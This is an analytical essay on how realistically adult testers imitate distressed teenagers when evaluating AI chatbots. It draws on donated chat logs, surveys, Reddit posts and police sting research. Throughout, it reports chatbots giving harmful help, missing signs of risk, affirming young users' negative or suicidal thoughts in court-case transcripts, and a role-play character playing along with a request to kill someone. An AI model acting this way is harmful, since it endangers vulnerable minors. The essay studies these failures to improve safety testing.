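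OpenAI and Meta objected to the assessment, though neither told Klein that the long test conversations were unrealistic. A Meta spokesperson said that the tests took place "before we introduced important updates to make AI safer for teens". OpenAI's spokesperson said that the tests didn't reflect its safeguards, including break reminders and notifications to parents. OpenAI is partly right, since the assessment did not evaluate parental notifications. But notifying a parent doesn't change what the chatbot has already told the child. Google and Anthropic did not respond to Klein, but Becker's Behavioral Health's *AI chatbots fail teen mental health tests* reports that all four companies acknowledged the issue and that some stressed that their tools are not designed for minors.

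A deeper weakness is that adults also played the teenagers in the assessment's longer conversations. The assessment treats these conversations as reflecting real use, in which it describes teenagers as "testing the waters" before they disclose anything. Marketplace's *Why teens shouldn't talk to AI chatbots about mental health* (2025) notes that Darja Djordjevic, one of the psychiatrists behind the assessment, worked with a team that simulated the teenagers. The scenarios drew on what the Stanford psychiatrists had learned from treating patients. That knowledge is real, but it comes from young people who reached a psychiatrist and spoke to one, and they may write quite differently to a chatbot.

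Common Sense Media showed that chatbots do worse with one sort of simulated teenager than with another. The conclusion that real teenagers fare worse than simple tests suggest also depends on the first sort being more realistic, which it may well be. But the critics who make this objection also rely on simulated minors.

A longer chat history may sometimes make a chatbot safer. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers saw parental alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so a real teenager's account might trigger a protection that a new test account doesn't.

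### How both objections can be right

Both objections can be right, because harmful help and missed risk are different failures. The true rate of each is the sum of *q*ₖ × *f*ₖ, where *q*ₖ is the share of messages of kind *k* and *f*ₖ is the chatbot's failure rate on them. The values of *f*ₖ differ between the two failures, so an unrepresentative mix of messages can push one rate up and the other down.

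In an invented example, 10% of troubled teenagers' messages are explicit requests for something dangerous, and 90% are hints. A chatbot gives harmful help in response to 40% of the requests and 2% of the hints. It misses the risk in 5% of the requests, where the danger is obvious, and in 50% of the hints.

| Failure | Rate on requests | Rate on hints | Test made only of requests | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
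| Harmful help | 40% | 2% | 40% | 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8% |
| Missed risk | 5% | 50% | 5% | 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 50% = 45.5% |

This test overstates harmful help about sevenfold and understates missed risk about ninefold. A company could fairly object to the first error, and a psychiatrist to the second. If the tester combined the two failures, and no message drew both, the test would report 45% against a true figure of 51.3%, so it would seem fairly accurate even though both parts of the total were badly wrong.

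Testers can guard against a wrong guess about the mix of explicit requests and hints by testing both and publishing separate results for each. If 40% of real messages later proved to be explicit requests, anyone could recalculate the rates as 17.2% for harmful help and 32% for missed risk. A test made only of requests wouldn't allow this, because it has no figure for hints.

A test with the right mix can still be wrong if the testers' hints differ from real ones. Suppose adults hint more clumsily than teenagers do, and the chatbot misses only 30% of the adults' hints. A test with exactly the right mix would then give a missed-risk rate of 27.5%, although the true rate is still 45.5%. Reweighting cannot fix this, because the error is in *f*.

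These are also rates per message. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for weeks sends many messages, so their chance of getting harmful help at least once can be much higher than the rate for a single reply. At 5.8% a message, the chance of getting harmful help at least once in ten messages would be 45% if the replies were independent. Replies to the same child are probably correlated, so the real chance would be lower.

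### Where the positions part

People on all sides could accept this arithmetic and still disagree, because they would use different numbers. Their disagreement is about three questions of fact.

1. **How do real teenagers write to chatbots when they are in distress?** This covers how many ask outright and how many hint, how often they push back after a refusal, and how long they keep talking. If explicit requests are rare, Meta's complaint about unrepresentative tests gains force, and so does the psychiatrists' worry about missed risk.

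2. **How good are the imitations?** A psychiatrist, a campaigner and a language model may each write a convincing 14-year-old, or may each write an adult's idea of one. A test can include the right number of hints and still fail here.

3. **Does the chatbot respond to the difference?** An imitation could be poor enough for any teenager to laugh at and still draw the same replies as the real thing, in which case its faults would hardly matter. But a small change in wording, or a few weeks of history on the account, might be enough to turn a crisis line into a shopping list.

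## What real teenagers write to chatbots and how they seek help

Checking whether simulated minors are realistic requires messages that real teenagers have sent to chatbots, and very few are available outside chatbot companies. The main published collection comes from one research group at the University of Illinois and may represent only 11 young people. Surveys and forum posts cover far more teenagers, but they mostly describe conversations instead of reproducing them.

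### The donated logs

In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to build a filter that detects risky exchanges between young people and chatbots. To get real examples for training and testing it, they interviewed 15 young people in the United States, 11 aged 13 to 17 and four aged 18 to 21, and asked them to donate their chat logs. The participants donated 344 conversations, averaging 11.67 turns, from ChatGPT, Character.AI, Poe and the chatbots run by Snapchat and Meta.

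The researchers split these conversations into 3,999 snippets, each containing a message and its response. Three of them labelled the snippets using a list of 91 risks and judged 918 (23%) unsafe. On a trial portion that all three labelled separately, their agreement on what was risky scored 0.84 out of 1.

The 23% covers anything risky that either side wrote, including sexual advances by a chatbot character and bad advice, so it doesn't measure the share of messages from a child in danger. The category closest to distress applies to 283 snippets, or 7%. It combines self-harm, grooming and other mental health risks, so we can't tell how many of those snippets mention self-harm.

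The finished dataset has 12,449 snippets, but a language model wrote both sides of 8,450 of them, so most of the dataset doesn't record what young people say to chatbots. The researchers generated these snippets mainly to add examples of risks that were rare in the real logs, which raised the unsafe share to 61%.

The researchers approached families through local high schools and online, explained the study to a parent on a video call, and got the parent's consent aloud and then by email. They wrote to the teenager only after the parent had consented, asking for the teenager's agreement in age-appropriate language. In a one-to-one video call, they reminded the teenager of the right to withdraw and explained how to export a chat history. The teenager chose which parts to donate and received a $15 gift card.

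This is considerate to teenagers, but it probably keeps a lot of distress out of the data. A boy who talks to a chatbot because he can't talk to his parents would need a parent's permission to take part. He would then have to let adult strangers read his messages, and he could leave out whatever embarrassed him most. *YouthSafe* acknowledges that relying on volunteers may miss some kinds of risk and skew the proportions of the others.

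### One sample or two?

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a second set of logs, which contains 253 conversations with Character.AI characters donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21. This set probably overlaps with the first, so it may not be independent evidence.

*Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reports recruiting 15 people and collecting 344 logs, the same number as in *YouthSafe*. The logs came from 11 of those people, which matches the number of donors in the Character.AI set. Some characters also recur, such as Michael Myers, the killer in the *Halloween* films. The 253 conversations are most likely the Character.AI part of the 344, although none of the three papers states that the logs are the same.

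If so, adding the two totals would count the same conversations twice, and nearly three-quarters of the collection would come from a single role-play service. The donors' ages run up to 21, so fewer than 11 of them may have been children.

The 344 conversations came from only 11 donors, so they can't show how common anything is. Each donor gave 31 conversations on average, and one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between conversations from the same donor is only 0.1, the design effect is about 4, and the 344 conversations carry as much information as 85 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.5, they carry as much as 21. Rare behaviour could easily be missing altogether. If one teenage user in 20 had ever told a chatbot about self-harm, a random group of 11 users would have a 57% chance of including none of them, even if every user shared all their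 conversations.

### What the logs contain

The conversations average about a dozen exchanges, but some took up to 40 minutes to read, or around 8,000 words at 200 words a minute. A five-turn test, which is longer than most tests, would end before the middle of an average conversation in this collection.

Much of what teenagers write to chatbots is fiction. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, the researchers showed parents and psychologists eight chat excerpts. In one, a young person talks to Michael Myers about fear, pain and the need for emotional connection. In another, the user asks him to drop the character's mask, and they bond over feeling misunderstood. A fictional president called Kamala Coconut comforts a lonely teenager about bullying, and a video-game hero supports someone after a toxic break-up. The other four excerpts involve romance, horseplay and a quarrel over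 acting roles. The researchers picked the excerpts for variety, so the sample doesn't show how often distress comes up.

These young people brought up their own troubles in the middle of a story, while talking to a chatbot character with its own personality and plot. Testers seldom imitate this. When they play a depressed teenager, they usually open a chatbot and describe the depression.

The chatbot can also draw out a disclosure that the user had not planned. One excerpt shows an exchange that a fixed script couldn't have produced. A character remarked, "I'm sure you have many friends, don't you?" The young person replied that they had been bullied, then added that it was because of their gender identity.

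Role-play makes some messages hard to interpret. In a log quoted in *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*, a user asked a character, "Can you kill my ex girlfriend?" This might be a line in a story, a joke or real anger after a break-up. The character played along. Users can also lose track of what is real. One participant said in an interview, "I sometimes forgot about this character is only a chatbot", and described telling it all about school and home life.

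Few examples of teenagers' messages to chatbots have been published, and some may not be real. *YouthSafe* includes an exchange in which a young user mentions being "used to being called annoying that's what the bullies would say". The missing punctuation and the offhand mention of bullies seem true to life, but the exchange comes from a test set of 797 real snippets and 2,124 machine-written ones, and the paper doesn't specify which kind it is.

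The logs contain little evidence of the most serious failures. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* takes its examples of chatbots normalising self-harm or suicidal thoughts from Reddit posts and incident reports, not from the logs. Such exchanges may be rare, 11 donors may be too few to include one, or people who have had them may not donate them. Signs that chatbots missed a risk are easier to find. One of the psychology experts who read the excerpts pointed to moments in conversations about break-ups or suicidal thoughts when the chatbot carried on without acknowledging the young person's pain.

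### What teenagers write about chatbots on Reddit

Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms, has much more material. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) examines 318 posts from Reddit's Character.AI forum by users who presented themselves as 13 to 17. Some had started using the chatbots for creative play. Others were struggling with their mental health and wanted a listener who wouldn't judge them, or had few supportive people around them. The teenagers tended to stop using the chatbots when they noticed the harm, got more involved in life offline or grew frustrated with new restrictions.

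The researchers found these posts by searching for words such as "obsess" and "unhealthy", so most of the writers think their chatbot use has become a problem. GPT-4o mini, a language model, picked out posts whose writers stated or implied that they were teenagers, and the researchers then removed irrelevant ones by hand. Nobody checked the writers' ages, so a 12-year-old or a 25-year-old could claim to be 15.

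A larger study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), analysed 3,930 posts by 3,523 authors. A language model again judged which posts probably came from teenagers. It treated a stated age as strong evidence and references to parents, teachers or exams as supporting evidence. In a check on 1,000 posts, the model found only 74% of the posts that belonged in the teenage group.

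That gap matters if anyone uses the posts to judge how realistic a simulated minor is. This method can easily miss a 16-year-old who writes about loneliness without mentioning school or her mother. The collection may therefore make teenagers sound more stereotypically teenage than they are, and a simulated minor who often mentions homework and strict parents would seem more realistic than it is.

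The posts are also written for other people. A teenager who describes a year of chatbot use to strangers is summarising it afterwards, with some idea of how they will react. The posts are therefore good evidence of why teenagers talk to chatbots, but weak evidence of the words they use when they do. Some of the published quotations aren't the teenagers' own words, because *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* paraphrases its Reddit material to protect the people who posted it.

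Teenagers occasionally quote what they typed. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas recalls being so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA still be fine?" His questions were direct, and he repeated them because he wanted reassurance, not to get past a refusal.

### How many teenagers ask a chatbot for support

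Survey estimates of how many teenagers seek help from chatbots range from about 3% to nearly two-thirds. The lowest is from England, where nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed had turned to a chatbot for mental health support, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*. Gotkine (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*, reports almost one in five. An earlier survey, which asked specifically about AI companions, found that 12% of teenagers used them for emotional or mental health support, according to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary from CSBA, California's association of school boards.

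The highest figures come from two American surveys with broader questions. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, surveyed more than 5,500 people.

| Source | Who answered | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandle | Adolescents in England | Mental health support from a chatbot | Nearly 3% |
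| CSBA | Teenagers | Emotional or mental health support from an AI companion | 12% |
| Gotkine | Adolescents | Mental health advice from a chatbot | Almost 20% |
| Common Sense Media | Americans aged 9 to 17 who use AI | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% |
| Common Sense Media | Americans aged 9 to 17 who use AI | Information or advice about health or their body | 57% |
| NPR, on the Jed Foundation's survey | American students aged 9 to 17 | Both schoolwork and companionship or coping with stress, loneliness or anxiety | Nearly two-thirds |

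The wording of the questions probably explains more of the difference between the two countries than access to chatbots does. The boy who worried about his chemistry test could truthfully tell the Jed Foundation that he uses AI when he is stressed, and tell the English researchers that he has never used it for mental health support. Access can't explain much, because 64% of 9- to 17-year-olds in a British survey cited by *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) had used a chatbot, close to the American figure of 67%.

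Common Sense Media's percentages cover only children who use AI. Among all children, including the 14% who don't use it, 49% had asked AI about their health or body and 32% had discussed feelings or problems with it. The survey also counts the summaries above search results as AI, so a child who looked up a rash and read the summary could count as having asked AI for health advice. Among AI users, 42% of those aged 9 to 12 had sought such advice, compared with 75% of those aged 16 and 17.

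How each survey found its respondents may also have influenced the answers. SSRS, which ran the fieldwork for one survey, says in *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) that it invited children through their parents. A child who answered with a parent nearby might not have admitted to everything. The Jed Foundation says in *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it gathered its responses between October 2025 and April 2026 at 21 schools and school districts enrolled with it. Those schools may pay more attention to mental health than most.

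None of these figures can serve as *q*ₖ in the formula for a true failure rate, because they count people, not messages. A girl who asked one question about her skin and a girl who confides in a chatbot every night each count once. The surveys also don't record whether a teenager asked outright or hinted.

The surveys agree more on who uses chatbots for support. In the Jed Foundation's survey, students who used AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Its head of research told NPR that the data can't show whether AI use contributed to this or whether troubled students turn to AI more. Common Sense Media found that among AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes, 45% had discussed feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of other AI users. Use was also markedly higher among vulnerable young people in England.

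Troubled children may also prefer warmer chatbots. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) had 284 American children aged 11 to 15 read two conversations about being ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised to be there at any time. In the other, it was kind but pointed out that AI has no feelings. Children who preferred the warm chatbot reported more stress and anxiety, and worse relationships with family and friends, than those who preferred the other chatbot or liked both.

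They judged a conversation they had read, and their judgments may not predict which chatbot they would use. GPT-4.5 also wrote the student's lines, so the study doesn't show how a child would describe the problem. But it suggests that a test limited to businesslike chatbots could leave out the ones that distressed children find most appealing.

### How teenagers tell other people

The belief that teenagers hint at distress comes largely from adults who work with them. Experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* said young people often refer to emotional pain indirectly. One said that if a young person mentioned being hurt by others, she would ask what had happened and give them a chance to answer. If a listener misses the hint, the young person may not bring it up again.

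These are the informed opinions of experts whom the researchers recruited through an online panel, and a relevant degree was enough to qualify. Nobody counted how many teenagers first hint at self-harm, how many mention it plainly from the start, and how many never mention it.

The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* gives more direct evidence of why they hold back. Many young people who turned to AI while struggling with their mental health said that it was easier than talking to the people in their lives and that they didn't want to be a burden. They also reported more obstacles to professional care, including its cost, a lack of support from parents or carers, and not knowing that help existed. The parents and experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* thought the fear that someone would break a confidence could also make a chatbot feel safer, even when a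 person was available to help.

In a Common Sense Media survey, 17% of children who had used chatbots said that one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only a third of those children said they had told a trusted adult, and 53% said they had not. Admitting to self-harm or hiding meals is presumably more embarrassing than reporting a chatbot's inappropriate response, so children probably keep those from adults at least as often.

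Most children say they would go to a person first. When Common Sense Media asked whom they would consult about their health or body, 73% chose an adult and 12% chose a chatbot, though 27% of daily AI users chose a chatbot. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* also cites earlier research in which young people relied on humans for sensitive subjects such as suicidal thoughts, even when they liked AI for relationship advice. If that still holds, teenagers may write to chatbots a lot about break-ups and exams and comparatively little about suicide.

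### Would they hint to a chatbot?

Findings about how teenagers confide in people may not apply to chatbots. A teenager who only hints at a problem to a school counsellor is partly protecting herself from the counsellor's reaction, and she may not expect a chatbot to react. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi review research suggesting that people expect less judgement when they confide in a computer than in a person. Teenagers might therefore be blunter with chatbots than with adults, which would make plainly worded tests more realistic than the psychiatrists fear.

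Fear of being reported could make teenagers less open with chatbots. A teenager who knows about ChatGPT's parental alerts has the same reason to be careful with it as with a counsellor. She might only hint at a problem, use an account that gives her age as 18, or switch to another chatbot. In Common Sense Media's survey, 71% of children knew that a chatbot might use what they type for training.

Teenagers can hint at a problem to a friend in ways that a chatbot may not understand. A girl can tell her best friend "it's happening again" and be understood because the friend was there last time. A chatbot without that history needs more explanation, so she may spell things out or avoid the subject. Role-play also offers cover that a counsellor's office doesn't, because if a character reacts badly to a confession, the user can treat the exchange as part of the story.

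Text lines for young people in crisis would be a closer comparison than a clinic, because teenagers there also type to someone they can't see. But everyone who contacts a crisis line has already decided to ask for help, and knows that a person will read the message and may call the emergency services. Even a complete record of those messages would be of little use for understanding a teenager who asks a chatbot about chemistry homework and then mentions not wanting to wake up.

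The objection that the messages in the tests are too direct is therefore plausible but unproven. The donated logs contain pain expressed through fiction, while the boy in Texas asked his question outright. Nobody has published enough real conversations to show which is more typical.

### Transcripts from court cases

A few real conversations have become public after a death. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* refers to two adolescents who died by suicide after prolonged conversations with chatbots. Such deaths have led to lawsuits against chatbot companies. Kim and colleagues describe the chatbots' language in the public transcripts as intimate, human-like and highly affirming. Sometimes the chatbots agreed with the young person's negative thoughts.

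Unlike simulated conversations, these records contain messages that a real teenager wrote over a long period, with no tester steering the conversation. The teenager also could not remove the worst parts before anyone else read them, whereas people who donate their chat logs can.

But the conversations that appear in court records are far from representative. A conversation normally reaches a court only if something terrible has happened, the family has found the messages and someone has decided to sue. Lawyers then quote the passages that help their side. A persona based on such a transcript would have authentic wording but would represent a very unusual child.

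The transcripts best support the claim that real teenagers can have such conversations with chatbots. If a transcript is genuine, a company can't argue that only a tester would have written those messages. The transcripts don't show how many other teenagers had similar conversations and came to no harm, or how many told a parent because a chatbot encouraged them to. Families don't sue over those conversations, so they stay private.

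## How well adults imitate children in writing

The direct way to judge a tester's imitation would be to compare it with messages from a real child in the same situation. Researchers who test chatbots haven't had such messages, but researchers who work with the police have. Officers and volunteers pose as children online to catch child abusers, and researchers can compare some of their conversations with ones that real children had with offenders.

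### Seven officers and one girl

The closest comparison comes from a British training course for undercover officers. MacLeod and Grant (2017), in *go on cam but dnt be dirty*, describe an exercise in which trainees posed as a real 14-year-old girl whom a man had abused online. The trainees read about 30 pages of her past conversations, then chatted for an hour or more with an instructor who played the man. Their task was easier than a safety tester's because they could copy a real child.

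Seven trainees did the exercise before any language training. The researchers then taught them to study the girl's spelling, her choice of topics and the way she used questions and requests. Three months later the trainees tried again, this time taking turns in pairs.

| Feature | The girl | Trainees before training | Trainees after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lol" | Never | Five of the seven trainees | Once in six chats |
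| Dropping a final "g", as in "lookin" | 18% of chances | Almost 90% | Just under 70% |
| "wht" for "what" | Always | 12% | 43% |
| Standard "yes" | 9% | Never | Some use |
| "yeh" for "yes" | Never | 14% | Still the second most common form |

The trainee officers invented spellings for her and missed her standard ones. Their favourite version of "what" was the clichéd "wot", which she never wrote. After training, they stopped using "wot" but partly went back to their own habits, mostly writing "what", which she never wrote either.

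MacLeod and Grant think the trainees were relying on stereotypes of teenage girls and of instant messaging. A stereotype tends to pick out what distinguishes a group, which may not be what its members usually do. Suppose adults drop a final "g" 2% of the time. The girl's 18% is nine times as high, so a dropped "g" is a good clue that the writer is young. But she still kept the "g" more than four times out of five. An adult who remembers the clue but not how often it occurs will drop nearly every "g". It is also easy for an adult to leave out an ordinary "yes", because it isn't a clue to the writer's age.

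Testers could make the same mistake with more than spelling. Someone inventing a depressed 15-year-old will probably think first of what sets depressed teenagers apart, and may put hopelessness into every message while leaving out chatter about maths homework. A readability formula wouldn't catch this, or even the trainees' spelling mistakes, since it counts "yes", "yeh" and "yh" each as one short word.

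The sample was only seven trainees imitating one girl on one course. They failed to match her, but another 14-year-old might have written "lol" in every message. To show that a chatbot can treat a child a certain way, a persona needs to resemble only some real child. Estimates of how often this happens are more vulnerable to poor imitation, because a habit that most testers share would distort all their personas in the same direction.

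The officers' conduct was harder to correct than their spelling. The girl mixed statements, short acknowledgements, questions and commands, but several trainees asked long runs of questions, as officers do in investigative interviews, because they needed a meeting place and a phone number. One instructor, playing the man, typed "why you keep asking who i am?" After the training, the instructors no longer criticised anyone's spelling, but some trainees still asked too many questions. Instructors also noticed slow typing and a refusal to talk on the phone, which language training could not fix.

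### Real children, volunteers and officers

Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021) made a larger comparison, with many different children, in *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*. They collected 60 American chats with convicted offenders. In 20 the offender was talking to a real minor, in 20 to a police officer, and in 20 to a volunteer from Perverted Justice, a group whose adult members posed as children online. Researchers have often used the volunteers' chats because the group publishes them. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) calls them the only available dataset of such conversations.

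| | Real minors | Volunteers | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in lines | 523 | 1,425 | 257 |
| Chats that mention the age difference | 35% | 95% | 90% |
| Chats that discuss phone calls | 55% | 75% | 25% |

On average, the adult volunteers' chats were nearly three times as long as real minors' chats, while the officers' chats were about half as long. Some of this difference arises because the officers' transcripts were rarely complete and their conversations often moved to another app. Still, the figures don't support the idea that adults imitate children in one consistent way that researchers could correct for.

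The biggest gap was in how often the age difference came up. Officers mention age early because they need proof that the offender knew he was talking to a child, but many of the real minors already knew the offender and had no reason to announce their age. The gap therefore reflects the situation as well as the quality of the acting. A tester who types "I'm 13" to a chatbot is in much the same position as the officers, since the test fails if nothing in the chat reveals the user's age.

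The researchers also noticed other differences but didn't count them. Officers and volunteers pretended to be naive and asked the offender to explain obvious hints, but real minors didn't. The adults also got out of awkward requests with excuses such as homework, an angry parent or a broken phone, which real minors rarely did. When a conversation became uncomfortable, real minors ended it sooner and more firmly, with "no" where an adult might write "idk" (I don't know). The adults may have been vaguer and more patient because a firm "no" would have ended the investigation.

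The researchers expected adults to exaggerate a child's troubles, but found no significant difference between adults' imitations and real children's chats in how many contained sad life stories or complaints about the child's own appearance. This is the part of the comparison closest to simulated distress, but it is weak evidence that adults imitate children well. With only 20 chats in each group, even a gap between 50% and 75% could fail to reach statistical significance. The researchers also recorded only whether such stories appeared, not how the child told them.

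Virginia Tech's *PJ vs IGDD Datasets* points the other way. It compares the Perverted Justice chats with private Instagram messages that young people donated, and reports a "big difference" between the language of adults posing as teenagers and that of real ones. The adults wrote very much like the offenders they were talking to. The project's web page gives no figures, and the two collections come from different periods. *Unfiltered* (2025), which uses the same Instagram collection, dates it from 2020 to mid-2022. *From Vulnerable to Resilient* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) dates the Perverted Justice volunteers' chats from 2003 to 2016. A real teenager in 2005 would also write differently from one in 2021, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from poor imitation and how much from changes in language over time.

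### How the impersonator's job shapes the conversation

Even an adult who could imitate teenage language perfectly would have to write what the job requires. In her doctoral thesis, *The DVL in the Details*, Ringenberg explains that officers and volunteers who pose as children are not allowed to make the first contact, suggest a meeting or start a sexual conversation, but they need evidence that the other person intends to commit a crime. They therefore wait for the offender to take the lead, and often respond positively to remarks that most people would find awkward or inappropriate. Together, the rules and the need for evidence make the children they portray oddly passive and agreeable.

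A safety tester works under different rules from a police officer but also has aims that a child doesn't share. The tester needs an answer that someone can score, and so may press for a clear one, as Clark did. The tester also has a scenario to finish, and so may keep chatting after a reply that would make a child close the app. No rule stops the tester from raising the dangerous subject first, so the tester is likely to make the opposite error from the officer and play a child who is too direct. Nobody has measured these effects in chatbot tests, but the police studies make them plausible, because the officers' aims showed in their conversations even though the officers were trying to hide them.

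These traces can give an officer away. A later study by the same researchers, *Are You a Cop?* (Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz, 2024), examined 20 officers' chats and 20 real minors' chats for moments when the offender became suspicious. Offenders grew wary when the supposed child worried aloud about risk, avoided requests, asked about details that could serve as evidence, or discussed proof of identity. Real minors' chats included similar moments that did not arouse suspicion. In those cases, the child was setting explicit boundaries, had real worries or technical problems, or had already built a close relationship and confided a good deal.

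The difference was in how a topic fitted the rest of the conversation, so checking a simulated minor against a list of realistic features can miss it. A script can contain a worry about parents, a change of subject and a half-finished confession, all of which real teenagers produce, and still combine them in a way no teenager would.

An imitation may also change how the other side behaves, which matters more for chatbot tests because they measure the other side's behaviour. Earlier work by Chiang and Grant found that one offender used open pressure and blackmail on real children, while conversations with adults posing as children contained neither. Schneevogt, Chiang and Grant (2018), in *Do Perverted Justice chat logs contain examples of Overt Persuasion*, then searched 622 of the volunteers' chats and found little openly persuasive language and no extortion. They concluded that such data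 are "not truly representative" of conversations with real victims.

One possible explanation is that a volunteer who goes along with the offender gives him little reason to use threats. Another is that the men whom volunteers catch may differ from the men who blackmail children. Only the first explanation could apply to a chatbot, because the tester and the child can talk to the same model. However, in their 2021 comparison, Ringenberg and colleagues found no significant difference in coercion between chats with real minors and chats with adults posing as minors, although their sample was much smaller and they may have defined coercion differently.

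### Being believed and being accurate

With little training, adults can persuade other people that they are children. Drouin, Egan and colleagues (2018), in *I’m 13. I’m online. U believe me?*, gave 16 undergraduates aged 19 to 38 a short biography of a 13-year-old girl or boy and told them to "chat like a teenager" in one-to-one chats with 262 adults. Among the partners who were told both the character's age and gender, 83% to 88% believed the age.

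The students changed their style, using fewer long words and fewer words associated with analytical thinking than the adults they chatted with. Those who used more analytical words seemed older. But style alone doesn't seem to have been enough to make the students pass as young teenagers. The average guess of their age was 13 to 14 in every version of the experiment except the one in which they gave no age, school year or gender, so saying "I'm 13" probably accounted for much of the effect.

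No real 13-year-olds took part, so the study can't show whether the students wrote like them. It measures whether an imitation matches what other adults expect, and those adults may share the imitator's stereotypes. An adult who fills a chat with "lol" could seem more convincing than the girl in MacLeod and Grant's study would have. A clinician's judgment that a tester's script is authentic is partly the same kind of evidence, though a clinician who sees teenagers every week has better grounds for an opinion.

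Young people are easy to fool too. Researchers at Lancaster University had pupils chat with strangers over a school network and guess whether they were adults or children. In one trial with 350 pupils, only 18% guessed correctly, and about four in five took an adult for a teenager, as The Independent reports. A later study of 785 secondary pupils found that 16% of guesses were correct, rising from 10% among the youngest to 22% in Year 11 (ages 15 to 16), according to Tes' *Textspeak lulls students into false sense of security*. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so scores this low suggest that the pupils tended to assume a stranger in a school chatroom was another pupil.

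The Lancaster team's software did far better, correctly identifying the writer as an adult or a child in 47 of 50 chats, even when the adult was pretending to be a child, The Engineer reports. The adults' messages therefore still contained signs of their age that most pupils missed. A language model might respond to such signs without being trained to look for them, so a chatbot could still treat a script that convinces every human reader differently from a real child's message.

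### How far the police evidence applies

The police studies concern conversations in which an adult was pursuing a child for sex. The adult usually led, and the child responded. A girl who asks a chatbot about skipping meals starts the conversation herself and chooses what to reveal. None of the studies tested whether an adult can write that kind of opening message convincingly.

The language is also dated. The British trainees used Yahoo's chat program, and "wht" and "yh" come from a time when many people abbreviated almost everything they typed. A tester could learn nothing useful from those spellings today. The tendency to exaggerate whatever seems typical of teenagers has probably lasted longer, because it comes from how adults think about teenagers.

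Offenders expect the police to be looking for them. MacLeod and Grant quote a dark web conversation in which someone claiming to be a 14-year-old girl got the reply "whatever you say Officer". An offender might abandon a chat over a detail that wouldn't change a chatbot's answer, so the studies are better evidence of the mistakes adults make than of how much those mistakes matter in a chatbot test.

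### Parents and teenagers answer the same messages

More recently, Zhang and colleagues showed ten short online conversations with a stranger to 51 American parents and 23 teenagers aged 13 to 17, who came from different families. Parents answered as if they were their own teenage child. For each conversation, everyone wrote one reply they thought would put the teenager at greater risk and one they thought would be safer.

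The researchers sorted the replies by what they did, and a reply could fall into more than one group.

| What the reply did | Parents | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| *Riskier replies* | | |
| Encouraged the conversation to go further | 44% | 58% |
| Agreed to what the stranger asked | 36% | 35% |
| Revealed loneliness or emotional need | 6% | 1% |
| *Safer replies* | | |
| Set a boundary | 72% | 67% |
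| Refused directly | 56% | 57% |
| Mentioned that a parent or someone else was aware | 23% | 17% |
| Avoided the question | 16% | 17% |

Parents and teenagers thought of much the same moves and used most of them at similar rates, which is encouraging for adults who write personas.

One exception was loneliness or emotional need, which only 32 of the 740 riskier replies revealed. Judging by the percentages, parents wrote about 30 of those. One parent's imagined teenager told the stranger, "I really could use a friend." Teenagers more often made themselves vulnerable by being friendly or asking a question back. If the same holds for conversations with chatbots, adults may write simulated minors who announce their unhappiness more readily than teenagers would, as psychiatrists suspect of plainly worded tests.

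These differences are only limited evidence of how well adults imitate children. Everyone wrote ten replies of each type, so a few talkative or gloomy parents could account for many of the 30. If the correlation between one person's replies were 0.3, the 14-point gap in the first row would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The teenagers also knew what the study was about and wrote what they thought a vulnerable person would write, which may differ from what they send when they are upset. Finally, the comparison covers what each reply did, such as refusing, but not its wording, so it would miss differences in the language parents and teenagers use.

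The study also accidentally tested whether adults' imitations of children are plausible. Its conversations came from Perverted Justice, so adults had written the child's lines as well as the offender's. GPT-4o then updated the language, and the researchers edited the result. Of the 23 teenagers, 22 still called the scenarios realistic, but they may have been judging the events more than the dialogue, since their explanations were mostly about whether such things happen to teenagers.

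### Slang

An adult imitating a child could easily get current slang wrong. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta, who was at a Californian middle school herself, and Giunchiglia (2025) tested 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional content moderators and four language models on 100 expressions from games, social media and videos. Participants had to explain what each expression meant, how its meaning changed with the setting, and whether it could be harmful.

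| Group | Basic meaning | Meaning in different settings | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Four models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3) | 58–68% | 42–56% | 33–42% |

Adults usually knew roughly what an expression meant but often missed how children use it. For example, "let him cook" can be encouragement or mockery, depending on who has just done what. Parents scored only 31% on expressions less than three months old, so a script with up-to-date slang could sound wrong by the time the results are published.

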